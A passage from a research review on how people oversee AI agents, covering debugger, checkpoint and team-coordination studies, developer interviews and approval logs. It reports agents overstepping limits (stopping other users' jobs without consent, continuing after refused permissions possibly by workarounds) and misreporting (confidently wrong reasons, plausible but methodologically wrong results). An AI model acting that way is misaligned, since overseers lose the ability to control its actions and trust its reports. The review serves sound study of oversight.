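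*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger that lets developers pause an agent, step through its run, and see how the code changed along the way. Six people used it while six others read the raw logs. The groups did about equally well on questions about what an agent had done, with median scores of 67% and 64%. But when asked to find a bug in the scaffold that had made the agent fail, people succeeded in six of ten attempts with the debugger and two of twelve with the logs.

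In one case, the bug prevented the scaffold from applying the agent's change to the code, although the tool returned a success message. Someone reading the log had little reason to doubt that message, but people using the debugger could see that the code had not changed. The debugger gave them an independent check on the agent's work, as a third bearing gives a plotter a check on the first two, so it helped much more than a better display of the same log would have.

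The tasks help explain why these gains were so large. Yan and colleagues asked specific questions, which directed people to the relevant part of the trace, and Hutter and Pradel's participants knew that the agent had failed. Magentic-UI's reviewers had to decide whether there was an error at all, which is closer to what a teammate faces when work arrives.

If the questions are too easy, even a good display can't improve accuracy much. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from a raw reasoning trace, 16 with one visual display, and 17 with another.

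*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how 36 participants oversaw a coding agent when nobody told them where to look. Many ran tests and looked at the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden defect. Participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied a lot. A manager could therefore learn little about the quality of a review from how much the reviewer did or how sure they felt.

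### A simple model of catching an error

These results are easier to compare if we split the chance of catching an error into three parts:

chance of catching it = chance that the display includes it × chance that someone attends to it × chance that they recognise it

The second probability applies only to displayed errors, and the third only to errors that someone attends to. These probabilities correspond roughly to Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions, with knowledge and perspective combined into recognition.

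As a hypothetical example, suppose the display includes 90% of errors, someone attends to 20% of those, and that person recognises half of the errors they attend to. The team then catches 9% of errors (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5). Displaying every error raises this only to 10% (1 × 0.2 × 0.5). Raising attention to 60% with the original display raises it to 27% (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

Because the parts multiply, improving the smallest one can increase the catch the most. A perfect display could increase it by a factor of 1.11 at most, perfect recognition could double it, and perfect attention could multiply it by five. But for a bug like the one in which the tool falsely reported success, the display may include almost none of the evidence. Raising the display part from 0.1 to 0.9 would then increase the catch ninefold.

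The parts also affect one another, which the multiplication doesn't account for. A longer trace may include more errors but get less attention. If displaying everything halved attention to 0.1, the team would catch only 5%. A good summary could omit some errors but make people more likely to look at the rest. A green tick might reduce both attention and recognition, because people stop looking once an item seems settled.

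Participants in these experiments had the job of checking the agent's work, so they probably paid much more attention than people do at work. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants caught 54% of the wrong answers. If they checked only one run in five during an ordinary week, they would catch about 11%. A large improvement in spotting errors during an experiment could therefore make little difference to a team that rarely opens the trace.

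### A spreadsheet agent that stops at each step

Another way to raise attention is to involve people while the agent is working. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an agent that runs inside Microsoft Excel. A user begins with an editable list of requirements. PISTA then works one step at a time, stopping whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps.

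At each stop, the user sees an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it changes. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the cells. The user can also ask questions or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original for comparison.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each used PISTA for one task and a version without these features for another. The plain version made all its changes directly and then summarised them. The tasks were typical office work, such as looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates. Each task had five parts that the researchers scored.

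Participants completed about the same share of the work with PISTA (53%) as without it (50%). An average of 2.12 issues were found per session with PISTA, compared with 1.75 without it. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the counts include issues the tool detected as well as those people found.

PISTA most clearly improved participants' understanding of the agent's work. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they gave an average of 4.38 relevant points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the plain version, counting points such as a procedural step, a formula or the reason for a change. They also wrote shorter instructions with PISTA, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result.

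PISTA combines several changes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of taking part from the effect of better information. Someone who saw the same formulas and explanations after the run might have understood just as much. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that displays the formulas and their dependencies, while 15 used the branches.

### When to interrupt

Frequent stops for checking burden the user, but an agent that never stops may continue for many steps after an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end with a few checkpoints along the way. A mathematical model chose the checkpoints to minimise expected time, based on the agent's error rate and how long people took to check, find a mistake and have the agent redo the work. Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited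 images and played a cooking game.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

For example, suppose an agent goes wrong at step 2 of a task with twelve ten-second steps. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo eleven steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it must redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. A mistake at step 12 takes ten seconds to redo whether or not the user checked earlier, so an earlier check only adds time.

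Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints. The study measured time and preference, but not whether people caught errors they would otherwise have missed. The simulated agents had only about a one in three chance of finishing without a mistake, a far higher failure rate than a good agent has on a routine task. Checkpoints save less time when the agent is more reliable.

### Better review or a part in the decisions

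Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires "not improved post-hoc review mechanisms, but active participation". They argue that each decision is easiest to judge when the agent makes it. If an agent treats blank cells as zeros, a person who sees that step can object at once. By the end, the decision is hidden in an average that looks like any other number.

People may also discover what they want only during the work. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study changed their goals after seeing partial results, and three who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day each wanted to handle it differently. A reviewer cannot find the right answer in a trace if it depends on a preference that nobody had expressed.

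But 16 of those participants' 31 results were still wrong, even though they could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that involvement in the execution could help when the plan was good, but that plausible plans easily misled people. Taking part led one PISTA user to trust the system more and feel less need to be thorough, though the study does not show whether that trust was justified.

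The evidence for better review displays is stronger on detecting errors. People found more errors with Wu and colleagues' diagram and with Hutter and Pradel's debugger, and they could do so after the run without having to watch it. This is useful because eight of the twelve participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do something else while the agent worked. The case for a display is weakest when it repeats the agent's own account, as the green ticks did.

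Which approach is better depends on whether a reviewer can still recognise the error after the run. A missing branch is still recognisable, and reviewing the finished run for it takes less effort than watching every step. An unstated assumption may not be, so it would be better to ask a question early in the run. The two approaches can also be combined. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that experienced developers combined oversight before, during and after a run.

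PISTA is evidence that taking part in a run improves understanding, but it does not establish Sabouri and colleagues' strong claim that reviewing a run afterwards cannot be made to work. To test that claim, researchers could plant the same errors in a set of runs and leave other runs correct. Some participants would follow each run step by step, and others would review it afterwards with the best available display. Researchers would need to compare the errors caught, good work rejected, and minutes spent in each group.

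Another limit of participation is that it mainly serves the operator, and a better interface would not change that. A PISTA user who stopped at every step may be able to explain the spreadsheet well, but a colleague who opens it the next day was not there for the decisions and still depends on the trace or on being able to ask.

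## Experiments on coordination in teams that include AI agents

People who work at the same time have to coordinate as they go, whereas a colleague who opens a finished spreadsheet can ask questions the next day. On a ship's bridge, people coordinate largely by overhearing, so a spoken bearing also informs people the speaker wasn't addressing. An AI agent cannot overhear a remark, so someone has to put it into the agent's context window. Other people learn what the agent has found only if it sends a message or they go looking.

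Suppose two developers each work with their own agent, and the first developer's agent discovers that a shared test server is broken. For the second agent to learn this, the first agent has to report it, the first developer has to mention it to the second, and the second developer has to type it in, whereas one remark would have been enough on the bridge. If each step happens 70% of the time, the news reaches the second agent about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

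If this account is right, people should need more explicit messages with an agent than with a human teammate, and teams should lose information that nobody thought to send. Several experiments are relevant, but most changed who was on the team without changing what members could see. Those experiments can show that coordination changes when an agent joins, but not that a narrower horizon of observation causes the change.

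### A computer player on a shared screen

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, replaced one member of some teams with an automated player in a cooperative video game. According to *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut, 110 teams of two had to collect ingredients for a recipe in one-minute rounds. Two teams at a time played on the same large television and had to avoid bumping into each other. The game's built-in computer player took over after six of the twelve rounds.

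In one experiment, a computer player replaced a member of some teams in a game where players collected ingredients. The computer was the better player, collecting 7.5 ingredients a round alone, compared with 6.4 for the average person. But in the first round after the change, teams with a computer player collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last round. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often. Performance did not fall in highly skilled teams.

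The players could still see every move on the television, so the experiment did not vary visibility. It shows that coordination can fail even when visibility is excellent. A plausible reason is that the players could no longer predict well what their partner would do next. Knowledge of the process is one of Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for noticing an error, and it seems to matter just as much for staying out of someone's way.

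Some of the 8% could also come from losing a familiar partner, because the comparison is with teams that stayed together. According to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also assigned new human players to some teams, but Kogut's figures do not include a comparison with those teams. When the interviewer asked whether any disruption would have had the same effect, Kogut pointed out that all-human teams playing beside a team with a computer player also got worse.

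The experiment's registered plan (AEA RCT Registry, 2019) would have tested something closer to Hutchins's claim by assigning some teams to coordinate tacitly and others explicitly before any player changed. The published abstract reports the effects of automation but no difference between the two ways of coordinating. The computer player also could not talk, unlike a language model, so a person had no way to tell it to move aside.

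### More messages to a partner that sees everything

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an agent based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. For 40 minutes, the partners shared a workspace where they could write text, choose or generate images, and message each other. Nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

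In the revised results of October 2026, people with an agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person. They sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Independent raters preferred their text but not their images. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two groups performed about equally well.

The extra messages match the prediction, but probably for a different reason. Every ten seconds, the software sent the agent the task description, the current text, the earlier submissions, the whole chat and the history of its own actions. It also sent a screenshot whenever the image changed. The agent therefore had little need for messages about what its partner was doing. The researchers' examples of messages to agents are mostly instructions, such as a request for a picture of a professional at a desk. Even an agent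 that can see the whole workspace has to learn what the person wants.

Ju and Aral did not vary what either partner could see, so their experiment cannot show how many of the messages a wider or narrower view would have made unnecessary. A pair of people produced more advertisements in total than one person with an agent, but the experiment had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show how much the agent added.

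Message style also correlated with performance. In pairs of people, those who sent a larger share of social messages submitted more advertisements. Among people working with an agent, those who kept to the task submitted more, and raters preferred their work. Social messages may therefore help people coordinate with each other but not with an agent. However, the participants chose how to write, and those who wrote to the agent more directly may simply have been more experienced with AI.

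### Agents that do not report what they are doing

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a study of longer tasks, found the opposite problem, an agent that fails to keep its partner informed. Its workspace lets a person and an agent both act at any time, without taking turns. Ninety-nine people used it with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 each for planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. They preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86%, 66% and 74% of cases respectively.

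Three of the researchers then read the records of the sessions and marked each kind of failure. They found communication failures in 65% of sessions and failures of situational awareness, such as disregarding earlier messages, in 40%. A session could contain several failures:

| What the agent did or failed to do | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Gave no progress updates or did not say it had finished | 33% |
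| Acted without first communicating or confirming the action | 29% |
| Worked without telling the person, who could not follow its progress | 23% |
| Took a critical step without getting confirmation | 18% |
| Summarised its actions inadequately | 14% |
| Missed an implicit cue to do something | 12% |
| Did not ask when a request was ambiguous | 11% |

A plotter rarely has to announce that he has started drawing a line, because people can see him do it. Most of the failures in the table are lapses in communication that would matter less if the person could watch the agent at work. Shao and colleagues note that showing the agent's actions on screen as they happen could reduce the third kind of failure.

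The study does not compare the 65% figure with a rate for human pairs, who would also leave things unsaid when planning a trip together. Not every failure harms the result, and all 50 teams in each task finished. The agents are also several generations old. The finding shows which failures to communicate bother people who work with an agent, but it is a poor estimate of how often a current agent would fail to communicate.

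### How much of the person's work the agent can see

People can glance at a shared document to see whether it has changed, but a language model receives only what the scaffold sends it. Shao and colleagues therefore had to build the agent's horizon. Their software notifies the agent when something in the shared part of the workspace changes, when a message arrives, when its own private part changes, or when nothing has happened for a while. If the designers had left out one of these events, the agent would have continued as though it had not happened.

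The horizon also depended on the task. For data analysis, the user and agent shared the table, the code and the text editor. For trip planning and research writing, each partner's search window was private, so an agent could not see which hotels its user had just looked at and rejected. User satisfaction was 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis, 3.78 for trip planning and 3.06 for research writing. This is weak evidence that sharing helps, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Shao and colleagues attribute the low score for research writing to users' expert knowledge and firm preferences.

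A smaller experiment compared the version with notifications to one without them, in which the person and the agent took turns. Twenty travel planners and 20 data analysts tried both versions, and 70% of each group preferred the one with notifications. The travel planners' satisfaction was 3.95 with notifications and 3.55 without. But everyone used the turn-taking version first, so they may have preferred the other partly because they'd had practice. The turn-taking version also prevented people from acting during the agent's turn, so they may have liked being free to step in more than they liked having an agent that noticed their edits.

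Ju and Aral's software could give an agent a complete view of a 40-minute advertising task on one screen with about 240 updates per session. A developer's working day also includes meetings, conversations and half-finished ideas, and many people would object to an agent that recorded them. Even if they agreed, the recorded text would take up context window space needed for the task. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the person's work the agent should see, just as Claude Code's designers had to decide which parts of the agent's work to show on the screen.

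### One agent for everyone, or one each

When each person has a private agent, the agents may also have to coordinate with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in simulations where several users' requests competed for the same resource. In one arrangement, a single agent received everyone's requests. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third, each user also had a separate agent, but the agents could not message each other. The users were scripts, not people.

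This design does vary what each agent can see. The single agent has every request in one context window, but each separate agent starts with only its own user's. The table gives the averages for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients whom agents booked in time while rebooking the patient they displaced.

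| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Test machines for 4 developers before a deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar, for 17 to 52 callers | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group's meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

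Paliskara and colleagues traced where the information stopped. The separate agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed orders, but it was in that agent's context window when the order went through in only 47–67%. The group kept the request 56–68% of the time when it was there and 19–36% of the time when it was not. The midpoints of these ranges give a rough overall rate of 47%. If every message had arrived in time and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 62%. That gain is large but well short of double, so late messages explain only part of the gap.

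A further test supports the view that unread messages contributed to the failures. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 kept the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, compared with 30%. Putting one agent in charge of payment did not help. A sailor hears a warning when someone gives it, but an agent may act before reading a message.

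In the clinic, by contrast, teams without a message channel did as well as or better than teams with one for four of the five models. With Opus 5, for example, teams without the channel succeeded with 81% of patients and teams with it succeeded with 69.5%, on the episodes both ran. The agents still shared a calendar and patient notes, which showed each agent what the others had done. A common record can therefore replace many messages, as the chart does on a ship. In the computing budget setting, which had no such record, teams without messages reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

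However, agents often failed to act even when they had the relevant facts. In the scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 missed, but did not make the booking. Instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from any caller and book before ending the call raised success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

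Agents built on GPT and Qwen models were too active. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge that the researchers did not check against human judgements. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A researcher whose job was stopped might not know which colleague's agent had stopped it.

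### When a shared view does not help

Sharing more information can also make agents behave too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents a choice of services and either shared or withheld the record of past successes. Groups from five different models still left capacity unused after seeing the record. In two of the models, with nothing else changed, groups did markedly better when the nine agents received different random numbers than when they all received the same one.

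Agents built on the same model and given the same text tend to make the same choice, so they crowd one service and leave another idle. People on a ship's bridge, by contrast, hear the same bearing but do different things with it.

The results for agents do not carry over directly to a human team deciding whether to share its AI sessions, because the agent's horizon and the team's horizon can widen separately. A single agent that serves everyone has all the requests in its context window, but the people may still not know what the others requested. Each person can also have their own agent and let colleagues read the sessions, as some of the sharing tools already allow.

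One experiment with people did vary a private aid. In *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado et al. (2025) had 120 pairs steer vehicles towards each other in a game of chicken, with or without automatic steering to avoid a collision, and with or without messages. They conclude that a realistic setting encouraged people to reciprocate but that AI assistance made them more self-centred. A steering aid is much simpler than an agent, and a game of chicken differs from ordinary teamwork. But the result raises the possibility that private help reduces the attention people pay to one another, even when they can see each other.

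A direct test for teams would give everyone the same kind of agent and randomly make the sessions private or open to colleagues. The researchers could put a fact that one member needs into another member's session, then record whether it reached the person who needed it and how many messages that took. They would also need to record how often people opened their colleagues' sessions.

### Who checks the whole

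The sailors in Hutchins's studies often corrected work that was not their own. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coder agents, all built on the same model. On one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

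The two goals were incompatible, and the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, which brought the average to $1,445 per patient.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A team's performance on one task therefore does not reliably predict its performance on another.

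The coders could read every file and run the whole program, so the finished system was within their horizon. But teams were less likely than single agents to test it on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people in a group are less likely to step in during an emergency. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

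That estimate has weaknesses. The researchers did not randomly assign the behaviours, and the AI model that identified them in the transcripts already had each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less. Calling a result "worse" also assumes that the single agent struck the right balance between missed patients and cost, since a program that misses more patients costs less to run.

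The remedies are more informative, because the researchers did assign those. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases the programs caught than those of the ordinary team, averaged over the models:

| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Safety specification written by the manager for every coder | 15.2 points |
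| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26.4 points |
| Both the specification and the responsible coder | 31.8 points |

Of these changes, the group chat is the closest to overhearing. It helped the two strongest models somewhat but was unreliable across the tasks. Having agents review one another's work was also unreliable. The specification worked differently from the other changes. Agents that had it did not test more often, but they seem to have made more cautious choices within their own parts of the program.

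The responsible coder had permission to change files written by any agent. Sailors learn to judge one another's work by moving up through the jobs. The eight coders had identical abilities, so they could already judge one another's code, but they had no reason to think this was their job. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own also improved results at every team size in Paliskara and colleagues' computing budget simulations.

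## Interviews, fieldwork and usage logs from people who work with agents

Outside the experiments, people decide for themselves whether to check an agent's work, and they usually have other things to do. Interviews and fieldwork show why they do or don't check, but depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Usage logs record what people did, such as approving a request or stopping a run, but not what they read beforehand or why they acted.

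### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and Passi, with their Microsoft colleague Mihaela Vorvoreanu, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week for work, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after a run, and grouped the answers into four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** the developer sets limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One kept a list of things that the agent must never delete.
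- **Joint planning:** the developer and the agent work out an approach before the agent starts. When a plan kept missing the point, one developer wrote the central lines of code and gave them to the agent as a guide.
- **Live monitoring:** the developer watches the agent's log or reasoning text and steps in if necessary. One grew suspicious when a conversation had lasted half an hour or more, because the agent then tended to do things nobody had asked for.
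- **Review afterwards:** the developer examines the result. One compared the old and new code, beginning with the most important parts and leaving small corrections until later.

The developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never went out of their way to read the reasoning text. Dhanorkar and Passi suspect this is because the developers had split their work into small tasks, so each run was short and there was little to watch. One developer, who found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

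Much of their effort therefore went into planning. A developer who has agreed on a plan knows what to expect and can compare the result with it. Seifert and Hutchins thought such expectations were part of the knowledge people need to detect errors. But planning doesn't give the developer access to what the agent then does.

Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, and most participants had generous computing budgets and early access to new tools. The researchers also note that their questions about before, during and after a run shaped the four categories. The study's age is a more serious limit, because agents have since taken on much longer tasks, and a habit that suits a five-minute run could be risky for one that lasts all night.

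### Shortcuts in review

The developers found it hard to review code they had not written. To change something as minor as a font size, one spent quite a while working out how the code was organised. After the agent fixed a mistake, developers often had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. They had developed shortcuts to cope.

Several developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One read the plan, looked at the outcome, and did not care what happened in between. This works as long as the agent follows the plan. If it cannot install a planned component and substitutes another, the plan no longer matches the program.

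Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are quick to read, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over $100, and the tests try orders of $50 and $200. Code that also gives the discount on an order of exactly $100 will pass both tests and still be wrong. If the agent wrote the tests too, it may have made the same mistake in both places. One developer thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code, but insisted that people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests.

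Developers also skimmed function names, the list of changes or the agent's explanation, and looked more closely if something seemed odd. One was reassured when the agent's actions matched its stated reasons, but both can be wrong even when they match. Another developer estimated that agents gave a wrong reason for their actions, with complete confidence, about 10% of the time.

The riskiest habit was trusting the agent most in areas the developer knew least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but admitted they could not judge Go code.

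Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is more reassuring if the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time, and that two wrong answers always look alike. If the agents err independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so about 6% of their matching answers are wrong (0.04 / 0.68). If they always fail on the same requests, 20% of their matching answers are wrong, the same error rate as using one agent.

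Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. That seems fair to the developers, who were open about the compromise. But the interviews didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, so they can't show which shortcuts a team can safely use.

### Giving up on the agent's reasoning

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people respond when an agent asks for permission to act. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Several interviewees skimmed the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because reading it took too much time or attention. In the survey, 42% said they had sometimes cut this reading short or skipped it because of time,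 fatigue or too much information.

One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely would turn them from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Deadlines had a stronger effect. With three hours to deliver something, another interviewee would test the result and release it if it worked, without reading any of the code.

The survey respondents could choose several ways of overseeing an agent:

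| What respondents do | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69% |
| Check the result at the end | 52% |
| Set limits in advance | 51% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26% |

Only a quarter watched the file names, which some Claude Code users had pushed to keep on the screen. The names may matter only to a minority, or fewer people may watch them now that some products hide them.

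People tended to overstate how careful they were. About 48% believed they read permission requests carefully, though 34% admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the latter figure is probably an underestimate. Similarly, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. An interviewer's follow-up questions can reveal gaps in understanding that a person filling in a survey may not notice.

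Visibility was poorest when several agents worked at once. One interviewee said of subagents and their instructions, "you can't really perceive that". Another refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Although many respondents skipped the reasoning, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. They may want to consult it after something goes wrong, without having to watch the agent work. The record would help only if something alerted them to the problem.

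### Plausible results in a biology laboratory

An agent's work may be flawed without any visible sign. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, then examine the outputs and traces to see whether the agents worked in a way that scientists would accept.

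Passi and Singh argue that a person needs four things to oversee an agent:

- **Knowledge:** an understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and where it is likely to fail.
- **Observation:** the ability to see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the means to direct it, for example by restricting its access to data or forbidding certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the ability to pause, redirect or undo its work before an error spreads.

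Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the products they observed emphasised intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

Passi and Singh's list overlaps with Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions but differs in two important ways. Seifert and Hutchins were explaining how people notice errors, and a sailor who noticed one could speak up. With an agent, someone has to build a way for people to act on what they notice. Passi and Singh also do not list attention separately, and a person could have all four of their components and still be paying attention to something else.

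In one laboratory task, a small light shone on fruit flies at intervals, and an agent had to compare their speed with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, which would have passed a check of the output. When the researchers read how the agent had reached those values, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, judged the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

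In a made-up example, five flies move at 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15 millimetres per second, an average of 12. An agent that looks only at the third fly gets the right answer, but one that looks only at the fifth gets an answer 25% too high. Data from one fly also doesn't show how much flies vary, so the scientists could not tell whether the light had an effect or the difference was ordinary variation.

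In another task, the agent had to label each frame of a video by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The danger was that Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up on the neighbouring frame. The program runs without an error message, and a graph of the result looks reasonable. But if a leg spends ten frames on the ground and five in the air, a one-frame shift mislabels two of every 15 frames, or about 13%.

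Ryo had a quick check for this kind of analysis. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a graph of the two front legs should show one going forward as the other goes back. If it does not, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone can read the graph in seconds without following the whole run, but it only helps if they know how flies walk. It can also miss an error as small as one frame.

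Passi and Singh chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't establish how often agents make such mistakes. The laboratory's researchers were also evaluating agents, which gave them a reason to study a successful run. A biologist who only wanted the fly speeds would probably have just used the file. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with Dhanorkar, so the similar conclusions of the two works are not fully independent.

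### Approvals and interruptions in the logs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what users of a coding agent do. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A session consists of turns, and a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) add figures on permission requests.

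| What Claude Code users did | Rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Approved permission requests | 93% | March 2026 |
| Approved permission requests | 97% | August 2026 |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% | August 2026 |
| Started a session with permission requests switched off | 25% of sessions | August 2026 |
| Let the agent act without any approval, in their first 50 sessions | About 20% of sessions | February 2026 |
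| Let the agent act without any approval, after about 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions | February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent, after about 10 sessions | 5% of turns | February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent, with more experience | About 9% of turns | February 2026 |

These counts of actions do not show how often people approved a request without asking to see more. The counts include an approval whether the operator studied the command for a minute or pressed the key at once. The two approval rates may also cover different users and kinds of request, so the rise from 93% to 97% is weak evidence of a trend.

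As people gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how rarely either group interrupts. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone.

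Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. About 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice slowness without seeing any of the work. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). This low rate is less worrying because half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds and users could correct the agent in their next message.

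Some of the rise in automatic approval with experience may come from which users remained rather than from people changing their habits. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much probably trusted it more than others from the start, and those who disliked it had stopped using it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

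### One dangerous command among many

A 97% approval rate could be appropriate if 97% of requests are harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

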